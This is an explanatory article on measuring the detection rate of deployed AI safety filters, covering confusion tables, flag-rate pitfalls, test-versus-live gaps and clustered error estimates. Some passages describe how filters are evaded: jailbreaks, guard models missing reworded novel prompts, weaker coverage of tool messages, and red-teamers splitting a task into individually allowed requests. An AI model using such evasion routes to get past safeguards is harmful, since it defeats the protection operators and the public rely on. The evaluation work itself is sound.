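# Interpreting test results for deployed AI safety filters when the true detection rate is unknown

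## Safety filters, test cells and the number nobody observes

A safety filter is an automated classifier that checks the messages going into or out of an AI model and flags the ones it scores as harmful. Companies that offer large language models add filters because training a model to refuse dangerous requests works imperfectly. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that get around this training. The filter is usually smaller and cheaper to run than the model it protects.

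Operators can count every message that a filter flags, but not the harmful messages it misses, because a missed message looks exactly like a harmless one in the logs. They therefore cannot observe what share of harmful messages the filter catches in live use. Instead, they test the filter by sending it messages they already know to be harmful or harmless and counting how often it flags them.

### What happens when a filter fires

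Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the documentation for filters on its Azure cloud platform, describes a common arrangement. Classifiers check both the user's prompt and the model's reply for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grade each text as safe, low, medium or high in severity. The threshold is the grade at which the filter flags a text. The service returns an error if the prompt is flagged, and withholds a flagged reply or cuts it off if streaming has already begun.

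A flag doesn't always block a request. When the biology filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flags a request, the request goes to a less capable model, Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Users can turn this switching off, in which case a flag pauses the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers checks that only return scores and leave the customer's own software to act on them, according to its *Concepts*, so a flag may simply be recorded in a log. Here, "flag" means that the filter fired, regardless of what happens next.

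### Configurations and message roles

A filter can scan the model's input, its output, or both. There are more places to scan in an agent, which is an AI system that uses tools such as web search. Microsoft lists four: the user's input, the agent's proposed tool call, the tool's response, and the final output.

Changing only where a filter is placed can greatly change its test results. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, ran one commercial filter at one threshold over 1,250 single-turn test conversations. The filter blocked 49.8% of the conversations when it scanned only the prompts and 9.6% when it scanned only the replies. They attribute the difference to the model having already declined or safely handled most of the harmful prompts, which left little in the replies for the filter to catch.

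A test result therefore applies to one configuration of a filter, meaning the combination of its version, its threshold, the categories it covers and the parts of a conversation it scans. If any of these changes, the old result describes a different configuration from the one in use. This can easily happen by accident. In Microsoft's system, an agent's settings fully override those of the underlying model, so a setting tested on the model stops applying once someone gives the agent its own. AWS takes the configuration with each request, so two steps of one task can run under different configurations. A filter's version can also change while the product keeps its name, as when Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it had rewritten the rules behind Fable 5's biology filter and retrained the filter.

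Chat models receive a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with a message role that shows where it comes from. System messages hold the standing instructions that configure the model, and user messages hold what a person types. Assistant messages hold the model's output, which in OpenAI's format can be a reply or a tool call. Tool messages hold whatever a program returned, such as the text of a web page. The roles vary slightly between vendors. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) separates OpenAI's own system messages from the "developer" messages of whoever built the application, while AWS's checking service has no tool role.

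A role label records where the application placed a text, not necessarily who wrote it. A tool message can contain a web page that a stranger wrote. OpenAI describes the user role as partly a catch-all for data that someone wants to give the model, and developers can submit "assistant" messages that no model produced. Testers can therefore put the same harmful sentence under each label in turn and check whether the filter still detects it.

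### The two-by-two table

A message is either harmful or harmless, and the filter either flags it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. The filter's log shows whether it flagged the message, but a judge, either a person or a model, has to decide whether the message was harmful.

The test by Hu and colleagues fills all four boxes because trained annotators labelled every reply. The annotators found 46 harmful replies among the 1,250. The filter, which scanned only the replies, flagged 120 and missed 30 of the 46 harmful ones. It therefore caught 16 harmful replies, wrongly flagged 104 harmless ones and correctly passed the other 1,100.

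| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 (hits) | 30 (misses) | 46 |
| Harmless | 104 (false alarms) | 1,100 (correctly left alone) | 1,204 |
| Total | 120 | 1,130 | 1,250 |

Four rates come out of this table:

- The detection rate is hits divided by all harmful messages: 16/46, or 34.8%. Medical statisticians call it sensitivity, and machine-learning researchers call it recall.
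- The false-alarm rate is false alarms divided by all harmless messages: 104/1,204, or 8.6%. It equals one minus what medical statisticians call specificity.
- The flag rate is all flags, right or wrong, divided by all messages: 120/1,250, or 9.6%.
- Prevalence is harmful messages divided by all messages: 46/1,250, or 3.7%.

The 34.8% figure is not a general measure of the product's performance. It is based on 46 replies, all of them cases where the model's own training had already failed, and Hu and colleagues point out that the filter is oriented toward short, prompt-like text. But it does show how far apart the rates can be, since this filter flagged almost a tenth of the replies and still missed about two thirds of the harmful ones.

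The denominator also matters. The same paper reports a "false positive rate" of 2.1% for the same run, which is the 26 blocked conversations whose *prompt* was harmless divided by all 1,250 conversations. This is a reasonable measure of how often innocent customers get blocked, but it is a different quantity from the 8.6% above, and a reader who compared it with another vendor's false-alarm rate would be off by a factor of four.

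### Which boxes stay empty in live use

In a laboratory test, someone knows whether each message is harmful. Sometimes annotators label every message afterwards, as in the example above. It takes less work for testers to write requests that are harmful by design, which all fall in the top row, and then a harmless batch for the bottom row. Either way, the testers choose how many of each to include. That choice sets the prevalence in the test and so partly determines the flag rate. Hu and colleagues deliberately included a high proportion of harmful prompts in their benchmark, and they warn against reading its rates as estimates for real traffic.

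They also replayed two days of that real traffic, 150,454 inputs. When it scanned only replies, the filter blocked 0.114% of them, or about 172. Privacy rules barred anyone from reading even the blocked messages, and the harm labels came from an automatic grader that nobody had validated on this traffic. Other operators let reviewers read flagged messages and sort them into hits and false alarms. Even then, the roughly 150,000 unflagged messages would remain unsorted, and any misses would be among them. The detection rate is hits divided by hits plus misses, so nobody can calculate it without knowing the number of misses.

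Most figures that companies publish about live filters count what the filter flagged. In a launch post quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involve no switch to another model, which means that under 5% of sessions are flagged. The August update to the biology filter cut biology-related switches by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. A filter that never fired would score perfectly on both figures. For harmful requests, the company says only that it verified that the new version would still generally fire, and gives no number.

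Even the two rates that involve flags on live traffic, the flag rate and the false-alarm rate, get confused. One example is the 0.38% often quoted for Constitutional Classifiers, an earlier Anthropic filter system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on its successor, reports this figure as the refusal rate on production traffic, which makes it a flag rate. Anthropic's summary of the same work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports it as an increase in refusals on *harmless* queries, which makes it a false-alarm rate. The two rates are almost equal when nearly all traffic is harmless, so the confusion has little effect on the number. The successor's figure, over one month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, was 0.05% "on harmless queries". None of these figures measures how many harmful requests went unflagged.

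### Two meanings of "pass"

The word "pass" can mean opposite things in filter documentation and in testing. When Microsoft writes that all of a model's outputs "pass the filters", it means that nothing was flagged and the text went through. Its troubleshooting advice on agents likewise covers harmful content that "passes through" tool calls. In testing, a trial passes when the filter does what the testers expected, which is to flag a harmful message and not flag a harmless one. A harmful message that passes the filter in Microsoft's sense is therefore a failed trial. From here on, "pass" is used only in the testing sense.

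A message can also go unflagged because the filter never checked it. If the filtering system on Microsoft's Azure is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, and the only sign is an error note inside the response. A test script that looks only for flags would record a miss if the message was harmful and a pass if it was harmless.

### An invented test

The later arithmetic uses an invented test. The testers start with 60 seed requests, all harmful, and write 5 rewordings of each, which gives 300 texts. They place every text under each of the four message roles and send it once through configuration A and once through configuration B. Each sending is one trial, and the expected result is always a flag. A test cell is one combination of conditions and its trials, such as configuration B with tool messages. The four roles and two configurations give eight cells of 300 trials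 each.

| Message role | Trials per configuration | Flagged by A | Flagged by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 300 | 291 (97.0%) | 297 (99.0%) |
| Assistant | 300 | 276 (92.0%) | 285 (95.0%) |
| Tool | 300 | 180 (60.0%) | 216 (72.0%) |
| System | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| The three scanned roles together | 900 | 747 (83.0%) | 798 (88.7%) |

Neither configuration scans the system role. Its zeros mean that no check took place, and the bottom line leaves those trials out.

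The testers also send 1,000 harmless messages through each configuration, all in the user role, and count any flag on them as a failed trial. Configuration A flags 10 (1.0%) and configuration B flags 40 (4.0%).

### Standard error, confidence interval and p-value

If the testers had happened to write other rewordings, the counts would have been somewhat different. Statisticians have standard ways to express how much chance can change a result, and results from Hu and colleagues can illustrate them. With the filter applied only to replies, 30 of their 1,250 conversations (2.40%) ended with a harmful reply on the user's screen.

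The standard error is the typical distance between a measured rate and the rate an endless run of the same kind of test would give. For a rate *p* from *n* independent trials, where the outcome of one trial doesn't help predict another, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 30 in 1,250, it is 0.43 percentage points. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many trials.

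A confidence interval turns this into a range. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that, over many repetitions of the test, would produce a range containing the true rate 95% of the time. A crude method goes about two standard errors either side of the measured rate, which here gives roughly 1.5% to 3.3%. Hu and colleagues use a method that works better for rates near zero and get 1.69% to 3.41%. The interval accounts only for chance in which messages ended up in the test. If the test messages are unlike those in live use, the true live rate can lie far outside it.

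In a comparison, the p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. In the same study, 523 conversations produced a safe and relevant answer under one placement of the filter but not the other. Scanning only the replies did better in 498 of them, and scanning only the prompts did better in 25. If neither placement had an advantage, those 523 cases should split roughly evenly, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 498 to 25 would be far below one in a thousand.

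A small p-value means that chance alone is a poor explanation for the observed difference. It does not give the probability that the two configurations are equally good, or the size of the difference. People misread large p-values more often, taking them as proof that two things are the same. When Hu and colleagues compared blocking flagged replies with rewriting them, the same 30 harmful replies reached users either way, and the p-value was 1.0, the maximum. They still did not call the two methods equivalent, because that claim requires a margin fixed in advance and a test designed to show equivalence.

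## Why pass counts do not give the detection rate

Confidence intervals and p-values account for chance within a test. Operators usually also want to know what share of the harmful messages in live traffic the filter catches. The number of live messages the filter flags can't give this share, even in principle. The number of test trials it passes can, but only under assumptions that often fail.

### One equation with three unknowns

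Every flag is either a hit or a false alarm. As a share of all messages, hits equal the detection rate times the prevalence, and false alarms equal the false-alarm rate times the share of messages that are harmless. Therefore:

flag rate = detection rate × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)

For the reply-scanning test by Hu and colleagues, the right-hand side is 34.8% × 3.7% + 8.6% × 96.3%, which gives the 9.6% they observed. The operator of a live filter knows only the flag rate, and can't solve one equation for the three unknowns on the right-hand side.

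Take a filter that flags 10,000 of 1,000,000 live messages, a flag rate of 1%. Both columns below fit that count.

| | Rare harm, good filter | Commoner harm, poor filter |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.5% | 2% |
| Harmful messages | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Detection rate | 99% | 25% |
| Hits | 4,950 | 5,000 |
| False alarms | 5,050 | 5,000 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.508% | 0.510% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 49.5% | 50.0% |
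| Misses | 50 | 15,000 |

Suppose reviewers now read all 10,000 flagged messages and make no mistakes. They find that about half the flags are correct, which fits both columns. The difference between 4,950 and 5,000 correct flags does not show which column is right, because a prevalence of 1.98% with a detection rate of 25% would also give exactly 4,950.

Reviewing the flagged messages splits the equation in two, but that still leaves three unknowns. One equation gives the detection rate times the prevalence (here about 0.5%), and the other gives the false-alarm rate times the harmless share. If the reviewers confirm 5,000 hits, the detection rate could be as high as 100%, or as low as 0.5% if all 990,000 unflagged messages were harmful. The low extreme is absurd, but the operator needs knowledge from somewhere else to rule it out. Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable, meaning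 that collecting more data of the same kind doesn't narrow it down. The false-alarm rate is much less uncertain, because it comes out near 0.51% whichever column is true, as long as harmful messages are rare.

Overall accuracy, the share of all messages that the filter classifies correctly, doesn't help either. The filter in the right-hand column gets 98% of messages right, but so would a filter that never fired, since 98% of the messages are harmless. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) argue that regulators should interpret "accuracy" as precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall, because overall accuracy is unsuitable when one class is much larger than the other.

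Calculating the detection rate, or recall, also requires an estimate of prevalence, the share of all posts that are violations. Recall is the number of violations a platform acted on, divided by the total number of posts times the prevalence. Facebook estimates prevalence by labeling a sample of the content that people see, whether or not anyone had flagged it. A filter operator's sample must likewise include messages the filter did not flag. In the example above, an operator who learned from such a sample that prevalence was 2% could divide 5,000 hits by 20,000 harmful messages and get a recall of 25%.

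### What a change in the flag rate shows

Operators often compare two configurations by how much they flag. If both run on the same traffic, the prevalence is the same for both, and subtracting one flag-rate equation from the other gives:

change in flag rate = prevalence × change in detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × change in false-alarm rate

When harmful messages are rare, the flag rate depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. At a prevalence of 1%, a change of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate moves the flag rate as much as a change of 99 points in the detection rate.

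Suppose 1% of live messages are harmful and both configurations perform live exactly as they did on user messages in the invented test. Configuration A, with 97% detection and 1% false alarms, would flag 1.96% of traffic. Configuration B, with 99% detection and 4% false alarms, would flag 4.95%. Better detection accounts for 0.02 points of the 2.99-point increase. If B caught only 50% of harmful messages, it would still flag 4.46% of traffic, more than twice as much as A. So whether the flag rate rises or falls doesn't show whether detection has improved or worsened.

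Comparing one month with the next is even less reliable, because the traffic may also have changed. Social media companies have the same problem with counts of removed posts. Wei and colleagues note that a rise in hate-speech takedowns may reflect more hate speech, more moderation or a different policy.

Anthropic's August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology filter is a real example. The company had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, accepting many false alarms because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. It uses the term "safety margin" for requests that are very likely harmless but that the filter blocks anyway. The update let more of these requests through, and biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by roughly 85%.

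Much of that fall probably reflects fewer false alarms, because the earlier filter raised many of them. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test of that filter, used 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark. The filter blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology, but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes.

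But an 85% drop in flags is compatible with almost any detection rate. Suppose the old filter flagged 1,000 biology requests and the new one flags 150 in the same traffic. If 20 of the original 1,000 were truly harmful, the remaining 150 could include all 20 or none. If more than 150 of the original flags were correct, however, the new filter must catch fewer harmful requests than the old one did. Whether that many were correct depends partly on what counts as harmful. Anthropic still wants the filter to flag "dual-use" work such as virology, toxicology and molecular design, which serves legitimate research as well as weapons. If flags on such work count as correct, they could well have made up more than 15% of the total at launch.

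Anthropic's only statement about misses is that the new version would still generally fire on both dual-use research and harmful requests, but "generally" could mean 99% or 80%. Detection may not have fallen, though the published number can't confirm this. Anthropic says the new filter is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, and a filter that separates the two better can raise fewer false alarms without catching fewer of the requests it should.

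When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) repeated the figure as 85% fewer "interventions" on medical and biology questions, and added that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. A policy change may explain part of the cybersecurity figure. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model, Fable 5.1 allows users at every access level to search source code for vulnerabilities, but the filter still blocks the same search in compiled programs. Flags on source-code searches can therefore disappear because Anthropic now allows those requests, even if the filter is no better or worse at detecting forbidden ones.

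### From a test score to a live detection rate

Since live counts can't give the detection rate, a test on messages already known to be harmful is the obvious substitute. In the invented test, configuration B flagged 297 of 300 harmful user messages. It is tempting to argue that the filter flagged 99% of harmful tests, so it detects 99% of harmful messages. The argument needs five premises:

1. The labels are right, so every message that counted as harmful in the test really is harmful by the standard that applies in live use.
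2. The test messages resemble the harmful messages that arrive in live use.
3. The trials are independent.
4. The mix of message roles in the test matches the mix in live use.
5. The filter in the test is the filter now running.

Wrong labels can raise or lower the score. For example, if the filter flags a harmless message that the testers labeled harmful, the trial counts as a pass although the flag is a false alarm. Dependence between trials mostly affects how confident we can be in the 99%, since B's 300 user messages are rewordings of only 60 seed requests. B flagged only 72% of the same texts when they arrived as tool messages, so the 99% applies at best to harmful user messages.

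Even a careful test can differ greatly from live conditions. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) developed a filter for nuclear weapons queries. Because the agency had to keep some information classified and the company had to protect user data, they generated several hundred synthetic test prompts from examples that the NNSA supplied. The filter detected 94.8% of the harmful queries and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, a far higher proportion than anyone would expect in live traffic. The 96.2% therefore can't be used to predict overall accuracy in live traffic. The high proportion doesn't by itself distort the detection rate, which depends only on the harmful prompts. Whether the filter would detect a similar share in live use depends on how closely real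 requests for nuclear weapons help resemble the synthetic ones. Anthropic called the testing preliminary.

### Public prompts and novel prompts

One way to examine how closely test messages resemble live ones is to give the same filters two different sets of harmful prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, did this with ten publicly available guard models (language models trained to work as safety filters) from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and others. Each model received each of the test's 1,445 prompts once.

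Of the 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from public datasets. Of those, 800 were harmful, many of them well-known jailbreaks, and 500 were harmless. The other 145 prompts were new, and 135 of them were labeled harmful. The harmful public prompts tend to ask for something openly harmful, such as a script that hijacks a computer to mine cryptocurrency. Most of the new prompts place the request in a plausible setting, such as academic research or a company's security audit.

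| Guard model | Correct on public prompts | Correct on novel prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard came first on the public prompts and fifth on the novel ones. The margin of error on the novel set is about 8 points, so chance can't explain a 57-point drop.

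These percentages are accuracy over harmful and harmless prompts together, so they aren't detection rates. Other totals in the study allow a rough estimate of the detection rates. Qwen3Guard correctly classified 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, which is 767. It also correctly classified 49 of the 145 novel prompts. Only 10 of the novel prompts were harmless, so between 39 and 49 of those correct answers were detections of harmful prompts. Its detection rate was therefore 29% to 36% on novel prompts and about 90% on public ones. A tester could get almost any score between 30% and 90% from the same filter by choosing how many prompts to draw from each set.

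Young suggests that the models may have seen the public prompts in training, but says the data can't prove it. The models may instead have learned one style of prompt, or the new prompts may be harder. The new prompts do tend to be hard, since Young wrote them and acknowledges a possible bias toward attacks expected to succeed.

Some of the labels are also debatable. One prompt that the guard models were supposed to block comes from a customer who wants a refund after the return deadline because a grandmother has died. Another asks how a company would detect and counter a disinformation campaign. A guard model that lets these through may be applying its own policy correctly, so part of the drop may reflect disagreement about what is harmful. The annotators' close agreement with each other doesn't show that the filters' makers would agree with them. So 34% is no better than 91% as an estimate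 of live performance. The study does show that a filter can score high on one set of harmful prompts and very low on another, and an operator who has only the high score can't tell whether the filter would do badly on other prompts.

Unlike a fixed list of prompts, live attackers also react to the filter. Anthropic says the cyber filters on Fable 5.1 "fully saturate" a fixed test of harmful examples, but it does not expect them to be perfectly robust. It therefore also runs a test in which an automated attacker gets up to 400 calls to the protected model, sees when the filter blocks it, and can go back to an earlier point and try another approach.

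Outside testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking the same safeguards. They never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but they reported 11 candidate breaks. In 10 of them, they had split a task into requests that were each defensive or educational and allowed by the company's policy. A test made of single harmful messages can't include such an attack, because none of the attack's messages is harmful on its own.

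### Whether the tested filter is the one running

The outside test of Fable 5 carries a warning that its figures are a snapshot, because the filter runs on Anthropic's servers and can change without any change to the model. The 43 blocks in 120 questions came from a filter that the company replaced in its August update. That change was announced, but customers can't always tell whether an unannounced one has happened. In January 2026 a Microsoft customer, Lee (2026), complained in *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* that inputs the Azure filter used to block as highly severe were now getting through with a "low" rating, although nobody had changed the settings. Microsoft's reply recommended filter settings that would block the inputs but did not confirm any change to the filter, so the complaint is weak evidence that one occurred. The customer reasonably asked whether the filter had become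 more accurate or less sensitive. The examples were requests for news about technology and about Yemen, which look harmless, but a few lost flags can't show which explanation is right.

Small changes to a filter's setup can matter as much as a new version. Guard models receive each message inside a template of instructions, and Young ran five of them with seven templates each over the full set of prompts. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1 point between templates, while the accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. A team that tests ShieldGemma with one template and deploys it with another has tested a different configuration from the one it deployed.

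The filter may also not be running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure, in its August risk report, that its biology filters did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people produced roughly 133 million exchanges there. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so there was no log in which someone might have noticed that flags were missing. The filters' detection rate on this traffic was zero, however well they performed in tests.

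Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent on those platforms in the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, all but 62 of which came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the safeguard tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is reassuring, but the check was also a filter with its own detection rate, and staff had no reason to read what it missed. The company concluded that other unknown gaps of this kind were now more likely. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) agrees and adds that people who claim to have beaten the filters may well have found a route around them instead of a jailbreak that gets through them.

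GovAI, an AI governance research organization, recommends a reporting practice that would catch some of these mismatches. Its *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* advises developers to report how adequate their safeguards are for each major deployment configuration rather than once per model, since one model may have different safeguards on different platforms and access tiers. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but vetted users of Mythos get looser filters. GovAI also wants developers to report how they reassess safeguards when new findings emerge. Reporting per deployment would at least attach each score to a named configuration. But it would have revealed the contractor gap only if someone had listed the contractor platforms as a deployment, and Anthropic's previous risk report had not considered them.

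### What a fixed test is still good for

A defender of fixed tests could accept all of this and still argue that choosing between two filters doesn't require knowing the live detection rate. If both filters are tested on the same messages, any oddity in the messages affects both, and the difference in scores still shows which filter is better. A team can also rerun the test after every update and treat a falling score as a warning, which software engineers call a regression check.

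The reply is right about the messages in the test, as long as both filters are tested on the same messages, with the same labels and scoring rules. Anthropic followed this rule with its automated attacker. After removing two tasks, adding seven and upgrading the model that checks for cheating, Anthropic reran the evaluation on four models instead of comparing new scores with old ones. The comparison also needs harmless messages, because a filter can do well on harmful ones simply by flagging a great deal. LlamaGuard-3-1B had the best score of any listed model on Young's novel prompts, but it wrongly blocked about 36% of harmless prompts across the whole test, compared with about 9% for Qwen3Guard.

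The ranking may not hold on live traffic. A filter's live detection rate is an average of its rates on each kind of harmful message, weighted by how common each kind is. If B is at least as good as A on every kind that occurs in live use, B is at least as good overall. If each is better on some kinds, the ranking depends on how common each kind is. On Young's figures, Qwen3Guard is more accurate than LlamaGuard-3-1B in a test drawn mostly from the public prompts, but less accurate once novel prompts make up more than about 64% of the mix. These figures measure accuracy, but a ranking by detection rate can reverse in the same way. A developer who trains or tunes a filter against the test also makes the comparison less reliable, because the filter may then improve only on the test messages.

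Regression checks are better at revealing a drop in detection than at confirming that detection is still good. If a new version of B flags 270 of the 300 user messages where the old one flagged 297, it now misses harmful messages that the old version caught, and the team can find out which ones without knowing anything about live prevalence. If it still flags 297, the team has ruled out a serious drop in detection on those 300 messages but learned little about any others. Anthropic's check that the new biology filter would still generally fire is similar evidence. It makes a collapse in detection unlikely on the kinds of request the company tried, but it doesn't show how many harmful requests of other kinds now get through.

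## When test cells are not independent

The standard error formula √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) holds only for independent trials. In the invented test, configuration B flagged 798 of the 900 harmful messages in the roles it scans, or 88.7%. If the trials were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about ±2.1 points. But all 900 messages come from 60 seed requests, and a filter that misses one version of a request is more likely to miss the others. The trials therefore carry less information than 900 independent ones, and the real margin is wider.

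### Where the dependence comes from

Each seed has five rewordings that ask for the same thing, so their outcomes are partly dependent and tend to agree, though not always. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes a set of about 10,000 prompts built around 2,000 seeds, in which near-identical requests can get different decisions from a filter. Its designers chose borderline prompts, so plainly harmful requests probably produce more agreement. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, found a similar pattern in language models when they turned harmful requests into templates and filled each template with several sets of details. Templates that drew unsafe answers with only some of those sets produced at least 60% of all unsafe answers.

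The testers also reuse every text across roles and configurations. If the filter often misses a sentence in a user message, it may miss it just as often in a tool message. Sending the same texts through configuration A doesn't change B's margin of error, but the two configurations' 1,800 scanned trials still come from only 60 seeds. The overlap also affects the comparison between A and B, usually by making the estimated difference more precise.

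Running the same messages again adds the least information. A filter that compares a score with a fixed threshold gives nearly the same answer every time it receives the same text. Sending B's 900 messages ten times would therefore produce 9,000 rows of data with almost no more information than the first 900.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for what repetition can achieve. If a model answers each of *n* questions *K* times, the variance of its average score is:

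(variation between questions + randomness within a question / *K*) / *n*

Repeating a test reduces only the variance that comes from randomness within a question. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions, answering every question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. A fully deterministic filter gives the same result every time, so repeats don't reduce the variance at all. Analysts who repeat trials should average the results for each text before calculating the standard error, because counting every run as an independent trial makes the standard error too small.

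### Intracluster correlation and the design effect

A cluster is a group of trials with a common source. Here, each cluster is the 15 scanned trials from one seed, with five rewordings each used in three roles. The intracluster correlation, written ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two trials from the same cluster. It is 0 when trials from one seed are no more alike than trials from different seeds, and 1 when all trials from a seed have the same outcome.

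Suppose each trial either passes or fails, and the overall pass rate is *p*. If one trial fails, the probability that another from the same seed also fails is (1 − *p*) + ρ*p*. B fails 11.3% of its trials overall, but if ρ is 0.3, a trial fails 38% of the time when another from its seed has failed.

The effect on the standard error follows from adding up variances. Each of the *n* trials has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). If every cluster has *m* trials, each trial also shares a covariance of ρ*p*(1 − *p*) with the *m* − 1 others in its cluster. The variance of the total number of passes is therefore:

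*n* × *p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, the ratio of the variance to what it would be with independent trials. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would provide the same information.

For configuration B, *m* is 15. With ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.3 = 5.2, so the 900 trials give about as much information as 173 independent ones. The margin of error grows by a factor of √5.2, from 2.1 points to 4.7, which widens the range from 86.6%–90.7% to about 84%–93%. Even a weak correlation matters with this many trials per seed. At ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size would be 375.

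More rewordings would hardly help. As *m* grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of seeds divided by ρ, so 60 seeds at ρ = 0.3 can never be equivalent to more than 200 independent trials. Using more seeds would help much more. If the testers had spread the same 900 trials over 300 seeds, with three trials each and the same ρ, the effective sample size would have been about 560.

### Clustered standard errors

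Testers don't have to guess ρ, because they can calculate a standard error directly from the results for each seed. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. If *s* is the score of a trial (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and *s̄* is the average score, then:

clustered standard error = (1/*n*) × √( Σ over clusters of [ Σ over trials in the cluster of (*s* − *s̄*) ]² )

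The inner sum measures how far a whole cluster is from the average. If passes and failures are spread evenly over the seeds, the deviations within each seed mostly cancel before squaring, but if failures are concentrated in a few seeds, the deviations add up and the squared sum is large.

B missed 102 of its 900 messages, an average of 1.7 per seed. Suppose the misses were distributed as follows.

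| Number of seeds | Misses per seed (out of 15) | Distance from 1.7 | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 0 | −1.7 | 112.7 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| 17 | 4 | 2.3 | 89.9 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.3 | 137.8 |
| 1 | 13 | 11.3 | 127.7 |
| 60 | 102 in all | | 468.6 |

The square root of 468.6 is 21.6, and dividing that by 900 gives a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. The 95% margin is again 4.7 points, so this pattern of misses corresponds to a ρ of about 0.3.

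That 0.3 is an average over all pairs of trials from the same seed, and the correlation can be much stronger within a single test cell. In this example, 84 of the 102 misses are tool messages. As tool messages, three seeds fail in all five rewordings, 17 fail in four, and one fails in one. The tool cell's 300 trials are therefore worth only about 79 independent trials, and the same formula gives its 72% detection rate a margin of 9.9 points, compared with 5.1 if all 300 were independent.

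Miller (2024) found similar effects in Anthropic models' results on three public tests of ability. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage; 1.88 times on MGSM, which asks the same math questions in several languages; and 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. MGSM is the closest parallel to a set of rewordings. It has 2,500 questions in 250 clusters of ten, so a ratio of 1.88 implies a ρ of about 0.28. The same calculation gives roughly 0.5 for DROP and 0.1 for RACE-H. A ρ of 0.3 is therefore plausible for a filter test, but the range is wide enough that testers should calculate the clustered error from their own data.

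### The cluster bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data at hand. An ordinary bootstrap draws individual trials and so has the same flaw as the ordinary standard error. A cluster bootstrap draws whole clusters. For configuration B, it works like this:

1. Draw 60 seeds at random from the 60 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it. Some seeds will come up several times and others not at all.
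2. Take all 15 trials of every seed drawn. If a seed came up twice, include its trials twice, as two separate clusters.
3. Calculate the detection rate in this new sample.
4. Repeat the first three steps 10,000 times and sort the 10,000 rates.
5. Cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% confidence interval.

For B, the bootstrap interval would be close to the one from the clustered standard error, but would extend slightly further on the low side because a few seeds account for many of the misses. The bootstrap is most useful for more complicated measures, such as rates whose denominators change from sample to sample. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents free software that does the resampling and also treats repeated runs of one item as a cluster. The software offers the standard Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals for pass rates too, but Chandrahas warns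 that both assume independent trials.

Several recent papers use the cluster bootstrap. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, has 1,249 rows derived from 152 source scenarios, and its analysis keeps all the rows from a scenario together when resampling. Neuwinger and colleagues expanded 200 harmful requests into 216,486 harmful and harmless prompts in 60 languages. One model, Olmo-3.1-32B, gave unsafe answers to 13.7% of the translated harmful prompts, with an interval from 12.2% to 15.2%. That interval is about as wide as one from 2,000 independent prompts. With 100,000 independent prompts, the margin would have been 0.2 points instead of 1.5.

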